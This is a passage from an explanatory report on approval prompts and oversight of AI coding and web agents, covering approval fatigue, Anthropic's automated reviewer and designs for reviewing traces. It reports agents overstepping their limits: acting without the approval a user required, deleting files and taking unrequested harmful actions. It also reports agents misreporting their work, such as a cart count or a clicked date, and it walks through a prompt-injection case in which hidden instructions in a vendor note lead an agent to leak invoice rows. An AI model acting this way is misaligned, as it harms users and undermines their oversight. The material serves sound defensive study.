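Coding agents usually show the command they want to run, which may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file, and the prompt doesn't show that code. Of 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information and 80 involved actions that went ahead without a prompt, with some reports in both groups. Some users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them per session.

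Users can't always tell from a setting's name when a prompt will appear. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the action was set to "Needs approval". It explained afterward that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it, so a user had no way to insist on a prompt. A draft is harmless, but people who choose "Needs approval" will reasonably expect to be asked each time.

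### Two errors and one misleading number

A person answering prompts can err by approving a harmful action or by refusing a legitimate one, and an evaluation needs to measure both errors. If it counted only harmful approvals, someone who refused everything would get a perfect score while making the agent useless. Counting only wrongful refusals would give a perfect score to someone who approved everything and caught no harmful actions.

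The number that companies can collect most easily is the share of prompts that users approve, and it mixes the two errors together. Suppose two people each answer 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful:

| | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Legitimate requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Careless reviewer | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The same approval rate in a company's logs can reflect careful or careless review, because the logs don't record which requests were harmful. Researchers therefore plant actions they have already classified as harmful or harmless, then count how many harmful ones people approve and how many harmless ones they reject.

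Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval prompts with people who don't work in software. In one part of the experiment, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. Participants approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others. The difference between these rates shows that participants could tell the two kinds of action apart to some extent.

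The 40.3% approval rate for unrequested actions depends on which actions count as going too far. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling. Without the phone call, the rate drops to 32.4%. Participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

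### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic published an experiment with longer sessions in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was studying how they answered approval prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text had changed.

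The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The remaining counts follow from these:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
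| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring the tester's approval as well as the automated reviewer's would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%.

The testers' catch rate also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed level. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows from answering many approval prompts. However, Anthropic does not say how it decided when each tester would see the dangerous command. Unless the timing was random, the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early, for example by clicking faster.

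Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers or its automated reviewer rejected safe commands in the same sessions, so the comparison covers only how often each missed unsafe ones. In an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 real actions from its own employees, the automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If the newer version is similar, its high catch rate doesn't come from blocking nearly everything.

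### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic used these figures to justify making its own automated reviewer the default for most Claude Code subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious they were or whether they resembled the examples Anthropic had used to tune the reviewer.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk may well read more closely. But other features of the study could have made testers more careful than ordinary users. They knew someone was evaluating them, and every session contained a dangerous command. In real use, nearly all prompts are safe, and people who have never seen a dangerous one have little reason to expect it. The true catch rate for working developers could thus be higher or lower than 13.6%, but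 it would have to be more than six times as high to match the automated reviewer's.

Anthropic also has evidence from real work, where it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. This is consistent with the experiment but can't confirm it, because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the analysis covers only flagged sessions.

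Willison (2026) readily accepted the main conclusion because, in his view, asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly would not make them safe. He also noted that the automated reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the reviewer withstands prompt injection.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is compatible with its results, because checking one important change is a different task from answering a prompt after fifty others in the same afternoon. But the experiment did not test that kind of review, so the recommendation is based on judgment.

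### Approval fatigue in everyday use

In an earlier article, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, they approved 97%.

The rise to 97% could reflect growing inattention, or better models that propose fewer bad actions. The mix of prompts has probably changed too. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, so they do push back on some requests. The rise is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions people let through.

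Many users say they don't read every prompt. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said close reading defeats the purpose of a faster tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

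About three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely at an agent's requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible way to save attention for the requests that need it, but it only works if people notice that a request is risky. Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that were supposed to stand out.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because the heaviest users both hear about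 more incidents and answer more prompts. The survey can't confirm this explanation, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about the dangers is enough.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked reviewers' behavior rather than relying on survey self-reports. It followed 400 people over seven months in 2025 as they reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. They approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people went down in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

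Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality. The agents received updates during those months, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. A code review also takes much longer than answering a prompt. The study makes it plausible that scrutiny of agents declines over months as well as within an afternoon, but it does not show how much of the decline is a mistake.

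These problems also occur outside AI. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on consent dialogs and phone permissions. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown before installation. But in 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that how well browser warnings worked depended strongly on their design, so poor results with one kind of prompt don't prove that every prompt is useless.

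### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Some harmful actions would get past even a reader who studied every prompt. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The job then goes as follows:

| Step | Why it looks acceptable |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the invoices | The job requires it |
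| The agent reads a note from a vendor | The note is part of the material, though it contains hidden instructions |
| Following those instructions, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv | Nothing has left the user's files |
| The agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor | The user has allowed this tool and this recipient, and the file name is unremarkable |

Each step is permissible by itself, but together they send the auditor the detailed rows that the user wanted to withhold. A prompt for the last step can accurately describe the tool, the file and the recipient and still give the reviewer no reason to refuse. To see the problem, the reviewer has to connect the file with the rows it came from and with a restriction from the start of the job.

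A full log of the agent's actions contains these facts, but the reviewer has to find them and put them together. Hossain and colleagues built a prompt that does this part of the work, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It has three main parts behind it:

1. A recorder captures the tool calls that the agent actually makes, and ignores the agent's own account of them.
2. A tracker notes which files the agent made from which others. A new file inherits the history of everything that went into it.
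3. Before an important action, the system works out the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and compares it with the user's restrictions.

A correct file of totals would also come from the raw invoice rows, so the system has to check both a file's sources and how the agent made it. If the record is incomplete, the system classifies the action as unknown instead of safe.

For the invoice job, the prompt quotes the user's restriction at the top and lists the exact file and recipient. The text above the buttons reads, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that sending the attachment would transfer it to the auditor. The prompt highlights the recorded events that support this statement, and the reviewer can open them. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it is one.

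### Four prompts compared

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 proposed actions, six harmful and six legitimate, for a total of 960 decisions. The actions involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

| Prompt | What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
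|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The same, plus the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log | The same, plus the user's restrictions and all earlier events in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The facts in the log, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

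Reviewers approved harmful actions 66 times out of 120 with the conventional prompt and 29 times out of 120 with the ledger. Giving reviewers more facts accounted for 27 of the 37 fewer approvals. Organizing the facts, which was the new idea, accounted for the other 10.

That last gain is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and cases, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% credible interval, the range they consider 95% probable given their model and data, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may help a good deal or not at all. It seemed to save about five seconds per decision compared with the log, though decisions still took twice as long as with the conventional prompt. Participants rated both detailed prompts as considerably more work.

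Participants did no better with the ledger than with the log when a violation depended on several earlier steps. They approved seven of 30 such actions with each. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others before reaching the final attachment.

Refusals of legitimate actions matter more in ordinary work than the table suggests, because legitimate requests are much more common. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 requests are harmful and the rates in the experiment hold. With the conventional prompt, a reviewer would stop between four and five of the harmful actions and refuse about 82 legitimate ones. With the ledger, the reviewer would stop between seven and eight and refuse about 140. Stopping those three additional harmful actions is worth almost 60 more unnecessary refusals if the harm is a leaked customer database, but not if it is an untidy folder.

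The rates would not hold in practice, because people who rarely see a harmful request will probably approve more of everything. Participants in this experiment judged only 12 requests, half of them harmful. Even with the conventional prompt, they caught 45% of the harmful actions, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The two experiments also used different people and tasks, but the gap is large enough that neither catch rate should be assumed to apply to approval prompts in general.

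The experiment also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. When Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software behind the ledger, it recognized 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. A missing or mistaken statement could reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have checked the log, and nobody has yet tested how often people would notice the error.

### Writing a better prompt

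Hossain and colleagues propose four design rules, each of which answers a difficulty in the invoice example:

1. Restate the user's limits in the user's own words. Otherwise the reviewer has to remember "summary totals only" from the start of the job.
2. Show the exact action that the software will carry out, not the agent's paraphrase of it, and check again if any detail changes after approval.
3. State the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it.
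4. Link every claim to the recorded events that support it, and show gaps in the record as gaps.

The experiment supports some of these rules better than others. Participants approved fewer harmful actions when Hossain and colleagues added exact details alone. The researchers added the user's limits and the event history together, so the results don't show the effect of either one separately. The log and the ledger differed in the statement of combined effect and the links, but the difference in their results was uncertain. Other evidence does support making claims easy to check, however. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that warnings about a compromised agent helped most when they interrupted the user and the problem was easy for the user to verify.

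For the museum tickets, the rules might produce this prompt: "You asked for two adult tickets for this Saturday, from the museum's own website, for no more than $60 in total. This payment is $58 to a ticket reseller, for Sunday, June 14." The buyer can spot both mistakes without remembering the plan or opening another page. But the software has to take the seller and the date from the payment page, because an agent that clicked on Sunday by mistake would still report that the tickets were for Saturday.

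Salerno and colleagues add that a prompt should make clear whether the user can reverse the action. They also recommend separate answers for refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. With only a "deny" button, the agent has to guess which the user meant. If a user refuses a payment for tickets because the date is wrong, the agent should correct the date, but a user who refuses because the seller is a reseller doesn't want the agent to try another reseller.

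Better prompts also take longer to read. Anthropic estimates that developers using manual approval make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At the speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 100 conventional prompts would take about 27 minutes and 100 ledger prompts about 55. Few developers will spend an hour a day approving actions that are almost all safe, and those who try will probably start to skim. For a ticket buyer with only one payment to approve, half a minute is worth spending to catch a booking for the wrong Sunday.

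## Deciding which actions need a person

The museum payment deserves half a minute of the buyer's attention because a mistake could cost $58 and there is only one prompt to answer. Designers can make the same comparison for any action. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the person's catch rate and c the cost of interrupting them. The agent should ask when

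p × L × d > c

The left side, p × L × d, is the average loss that asking prevents. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. A person who stops a share d of harmful actions reduces this to p × L × (1 − d).

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of causing a $500 loss, and interrupting someone to review it costs $2 (three minutes at $40 an hour). A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions saves an average of $8 per prompt (0.02 × $500 × 0.8), so asking is worthwhile. A reviewer who catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, saves $1.36, less than the interruption costs. The break-even catch rate is 20%. At 13.6%, asking is worthwhile only if the possible loss is more than about $735.

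The cost of interrupting should also include the work wasted when people refuse legitimate actions by mistake. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers refused about 8% of legitimate actions with the conventional prompt. If each mistaken refusal wastes $5 of work, these refusals add an average of about 40 cents to the cost of each prompt for a legitimate action.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

This rule is a simplified relative of the one that Horvitz described in 1999 for LookOut, the calendar assistant. LookOut chose between acting, asking and doing nothing by comparing their expected values. The designer or the user gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1. With invented values, the comparison might look like this:

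| | User wants a meeting scheduled | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If q is the probability that the user wants a meeting, acting is worth q, doing nothing is worth 1 − q, and asking is worth 0.8q + 0.7(1 − q). Doing nothing is best when q is below 27%, asking between 27% and 78%, and acting above 78%. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and the same is true of an unwanted question. If the value of asking a user who doesn't want a meeting falls from 0.7 to 0.5, asking is best only between 38% and 71%. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly instead of specifying these values.

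Horvitz's formulas have no separate term for whether the user answers correctly. That is reasonable for "Do you want to schedule this meeting?", because people usually know what they want. But a user who is asked "May I run this command?" may not understand the command or may not read it, so a rule for agents needs to include the catch rate d.

### How extra prompts weaken the others

In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell as the prompts in a session added up. If the number of prompts caused even part of that fall, each new prompt makes the others less useful, and a designer who applies the rule to one action at a time will have the agent ask too often.

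Suppose a job includes five payments, each with an expected loss of $10, and 45 harmless steps. If the agent asks only about the payments and the person catches half of the bad ones, the prompts save $25 and cost $10. If the agent asks about all 50 steps and the catch rate drops to 10%, the prompts save $5 and cost $100. Even if answering took no time, the 45 extra prompts would add $20 in expected losses because the person would be less attentive. These figures are invented, but they show why the threshold for asking should be higher than one based on c alone.

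To use the rule, software needs estimates of p and L before each action. Designers get these estimates from fixed rules, a model that judges each action, or the agent's own uncertainty.

### Rules on reversibility and scope

Designers usually rely on fixed rules instead of estimating L, the loss from a wrong action. If the user can reverse an action, the loss is only what it takes to reverse it, so a file edit with a saved earlier version needs less review than a payment. An action confined to one project folder also needs less review than one that reaches a shared server, because it can do less damage.

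In Luo and Leon-Garcia's proposed design, the developer lists in advance where human review is mandatory, where an agent may request it, and where it is unnecessary. Software outside the agent enforces the list and can allow an action, block it, pass it to a person, or "sanitize" it, for example by removing confidential details from a message before sending it. Sanitizing deals with some risks without involving a person.

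Such rules are predictable and take few resources to apply, but many of the limits people care about can't be written this way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written as plain instructions for Claude Code. An automated analysis estimated that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and a comparison with human labels showed that this estimate was too high. A permission rule can match a command, a file path or a web domain, so it can't enforce "never commit secrets" (never save passwords or keys in the project's history), which depends on what is in the file.

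### Magentic-UI's action guards

The same command or click can be harmless in one place and costly in another. Mozannar and colleagues handle this in Magentic-UI with action guards, which combine fixed labels with a model's judgment. The developer gives every type of action one of three labels:

| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The action goes ahead |
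| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A model decides whether the user must approve it |
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve it |

On the museum's website, scrolling through the calendar needs no approval. Clicking a date and clicking "Pay now" are the same type of action, so the model has to use the context to tell them apart.

People disagree about which actions need approval. Half of Magentic-UI's twelve testers thought adding items to a shopping cart was too low-risk to need it. Two thought the number of approvals was about right, and two preferred more than were strictly necessary. Four wanted to approve payments, and four asked for a third option besides approving and refusing, so that they could change the plan at that point. The study recorded testers' opinions of the prompts, which are useful for setting c but don't show how many harmful actions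 the guards would stop.

### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also ask the user for help because it is stuck or unsure. Magentic-UI is instructed to try the other agents before asking the user. Mozannar and colleagues chose this instruction by experimenting informally with the system, because they had no data showing when an interruption was the right choice.

They then tested the arrangement with two simulated users, which were language models told to respond as a person would. The agents ran on GPT-4o and attempted 162 questions from the GAIA benchmark. One simulated user also ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question. The other ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, without the plans.

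| | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | – |
| User with extra information | 51.9% | 10% |
| User with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |

The informed user added about 35 correct answers, but the agent asked for help in only about 16 tasks. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, more than half of the gain would have come from something else. The simulated users also gave feedback on the plans and supplied an answer whenever Magentic-UI failed to produce one. The informed user supplied such answers in 18% of tasks.

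Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time. But real people also get tired, and they may know less than a user who has the solution plan. The experiment provides stronger evidence that outside knowledge helps an agent than that this agent asked for help at the right moments.

Another approach is to estimate a model's uncertainty by comparing several of its answers to the same problem. *Functional Entropy* (2026) does this for computer code, using an automated judge to group answers that behave alike. The more the answers are spread across different groups, the higher the estimated uncertainty. The judge sometimes separates equivalent answers, which overstates the uncertainty. In an agent, that error would lead to unnecessary questions, which is usually safer than failing to ask a necessary one.

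Neither approach works well for errors that the agent makes with confidence, because it is unlikely to ask the user about them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use commercial agents and found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. In one travel-planning task, the agent's list of actions recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

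### When to check a long task

Zhou and colleagues also worked out how often a user should check an agent that sometimes makes such errors. Seven of their eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Participants typically checked whether the result was right, searched the steps for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. Checking more often adds confirmation time but leaves fewer steps to search and redo.

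Their model finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is the sum of three parts:

- the time to confirm the state after step j
- the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task
- for each step m that could contain the first mistake, the probability that it does, multiplied by the time to find the mistake, correct it, redo steps m to j and finish the task from there

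If each step k succeeds with probability s(k), the probability that the first mistake after step i is at step m is s(i + 1) × … × s(m − 1) × (1 − s(m)). The algorithm works backward from the end of the task, finding the best next check from every possible starting point.

The success probabilities can come from benchmarks at first, and the software can update them as the agent succeeds or fails. For example, the estimate might start with the equivalent of nine successes and one failure, or 90%. After three more successes and two failures, it would be 12 out of 15, or 80%, and the schedule would include more checks.

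Forty-eight people from a university tested the schedule on simulated shopping, image editing and cooking-game tasks. Compared with checking only at the end, it reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of the participants preferred it. Tasks took about 29% less time than with a single check at the end when the mistake came early, about 2% less when it came in the middle, and 4.5% more when it came late. Participants expected few checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, but the agent often failed at it, so a schedule based on real error rates can annoy people on tasks where they need the checks.

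The experiment favored frequent checks because six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake. The model also assumes that users will recognize any wrong result they look at, which amounts to setting d at 100%. But in the earlier study with eight people, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials.

More importantly, the model counts only time and assumes the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the step, which works for filling a shopping cart but not for making a payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and other risks, and require checks before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems. An agent buying tickets could then follow the schedule while it searches and still stop before every purchase.

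### Automated review in Claude Code

If a person's catch rate is low and each prompt costs money, a model may be a better reviewer for most actions. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, works on this principle. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. It reviews an action as follows:

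1. The harness applies fixed rules. Reading and searching files are always allowed, and so are edits inside the project, because the user can review them afterward. Users' own rules that block an action or require a prompt still apply, but auto mode suspends rules that would let almost any command through.
2. A second model, the automated reviewer, makes a quick yes-or-no decision on most other actions, with instructions to err toward blocking.
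3. If the quick check flags an action, the reviewer reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
4. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision returns to the person. If the agent is running without anyone to ask, the session ends.

Claude Code denies an action if the reviewer fails to return a verdict, according to Anthropic's documentation. This fits the rule, since p is unknown for an unreviewed action and a needless block usually requires only a retry.

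Anthropic tested the system in March on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check and longer reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The longer reasoning in the second step avoids most needless blocks but lets through more dangerous actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one in 1,000 actions is dangerous, then over 100,000 actions the second step prevents about 8,100 needless blocks and lets through about ten more dangerous actions. That is probably worthwhile for a developer editing a personal website, but probably not for a hospital's patient database.

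The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the 52 cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The reviewer may do better or worse on those.

Anthropic has since changed the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which tested it with artificial attacks and suggested improvements. The main change gave the reviewer more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on the artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks it had not seen while making the changes. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use.

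Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in websites and files could make agents take harmful actions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The models evidently resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

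### What flagged sessions can show

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real work comes closer to answering the important question of whether people suffer less harm with automated review. A model graded the sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had requested the action.

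In 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review, the agent took an unrequested action that scored at least 7 for harm. Anthropic found a gap between the two at every severity level it tested.

Flagged sessions are a selected sample, though, and selection alone could produce such a gap. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, 100 of them seriously harmful, the two modes would be equally dangerous. Suppose the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, but flagged 1,587 manual sessions in total and 4,167 sessions with automated review, perhaps because long unattended runs look more unusual. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged sessions with automated review, matching Anthropic's percentages. Selection could also bias the comparison the other way, making automated review look less safe than it is.

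To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harmful sessions as a share of all sessions, or grade a random sample that includes unflagged sessions. The existing sample is also limited to accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users had chosen their own mode. A company could find out whether the reviewer causes the difference by assigning the mode at random.

### One model checking another

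Automated review relies on one fallible model to check another. Claude Code's reviewer is also a Claude model by default, so it may make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, if both misread "clean up the old files" in the same way, the review won't catch the error.

The design reduces this risk somewhat because the reviewer judges the agent's actions from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without seeing the agent's explanations. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions when it also saw the explanations and the results of tool calls.

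Shared errors may still be part of the problem. The March version missed 17% of the real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out sensitive data. We would expect this gap if a reviewer is worst at catching mistakes that a similar model would make. But the gap could also come from the different kinds of actions in the two sets, since sending out a password is easier to recognize as wrong than deleting a file the user may have wanted to keep. The 17% already includes any errors the two models share on the 52 real actions, because real agents had attempted them.

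People have blind spots too, and in Anthropic's experiment they missed far more than the reviewer did. The objection is therefore a better argument for keeping some protections that don't depend on any model's judgment than for going back to a prompt for every command. One such protection is an account without permission to delete live data. Luo and Leon-Garcia similarly describe checks by models as probabilistic enforcement, not absolute assurance, and use fixed rules for permissions and resource limits.

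### What is left for people

Automated review also affects when it is worth asking a person. In the earlier example, an action had a 2% chance of causing a $500 loss. If an automated reviewer stops 83% of such harmful actions, an action it allows has only about a 0.35% chance of being harmful, and the expected loss falls from $10 to about $1.70. A $2 interruption would then not be worthwhile, even if the person caught every remaining error.

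With $50,000 at stake, the expected loss after automated review is still about $170. A person who caught 5% of what the reviewer missed would save nearly $9, so asking them would be worthwhile. Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed. Human review is therefore most useful for rare actions that could cause very large losses. People are also more likely to read a prompt carefully if they seldom see one.

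People also set the reviewer's limits. Anthropic lets them name the code repositories, storage and web domains their organization trusts, so the reviewer stops blocking routine internal work. Organizations can also add actions the reviewer must never allow, even if a user requests them. These settings matter more than most single approvals because they affect every later session, and a domain someone adds in a hurry stays trusted until someone removes it.

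The user's other task is to review appeals. Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, describes a list of recently blocked actions from which the user can retry one with manual approval. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the March error rates hold, about one blocked action in six is dangerous, so reviewing an appeal is a much better use of attention than answering an ordinary prompt. But the other five are false alarms, and a user who has overruled the reviewer five times without trouble may not look closely at the sixth block. The limit of 20 blocks has a similar weakness, since false alarms alone would trigger it in a session with 5,000 harmless actions.

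Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who already checked every action carefully. It warns in its documentation that the mode does not guarantee safety, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can write a rule that forces a prompt for a particular action, such as releasing new software to customers, even in auto mode. The prompt then appears whether or not the agent or the reviewer recognizes the danger, but someone has to think of the action beforehand. The person who lost 15 years of family photographs had only asked an agent to tidy a desktop, and few people would write a rule for that.

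## Showing the agent's work so that errors can be found

When no rule or reviewer stops an action, the user can notice a mistake only by looking at what the agent did. Most agents provide a trace for this purpose. The person who lost the family photographs might have found the deletion in a trace, but would have had to pick out one line among many harmless ones.

### Too much to read, or too little to check

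Magentic-UI's trace is typical of what agents display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe five kinds of information in it:

- the plan, divided into steps
- each action, with the agent's reason for it
- screenshots of the browser, which the user can open from the matching action
- a short summary of each group of actions
- a final answer with a summary of the process

Other products add links to the web pages that the agent used.

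Most of a full trace is useless for checking the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 runs by web agents and marked every step a person would need to see to verify the result. The average run had about 12 steps on five pages, but only three steps and two pages were needed. The rest was loading pages, scrolling, dead ends and repeated attempts. The marking took about 20 hours, or about 12 minutes per run, which is longer than many of these tasks would take by hand.

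A summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out the detail that is wrong. For example, the summary "Compared annual passes with daily tickets" may be accurate even if the agent made up one of the prices.

### Ten wrong answers about aquarium passes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research on how well people find errors in such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI on three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, collecting a website's tuna appetizers in a file, and calculating how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. The sessions appear to be the same ones in which Mozannar and colleagues collected opinions on plans and approvals, so the two papers are not independent evidence about Magentic-UI.

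In the completed attempts, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium answers. The most common fault in the aquarium task, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. An estimate that is $5 too low changes the result by $20 for each child who needs a ticket, but the final figure doesn't look odd.

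The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants realized this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for two side dishes. The agent wrote that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

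The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this the trace caused. Participants were also handling three tasks at once, and some accepted imperfect results. One was happy with five of the six tuna recipes. The right answer also depended partly on preference. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. But users can make that choice only if they know the price varies.

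### Flowchart, citation or specification

The researchers next tried three shorter ways to present a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation design gave the answer in a few sentences, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions.

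Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier sessions, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. The researchers prepared all the displays by hand, as is common when testing a design before building it. Each design had its own three tasks, two that the agent had answered wrongly and one that it had answered correctly. Participants always had access to the full trace.

| Design | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time per task |
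|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
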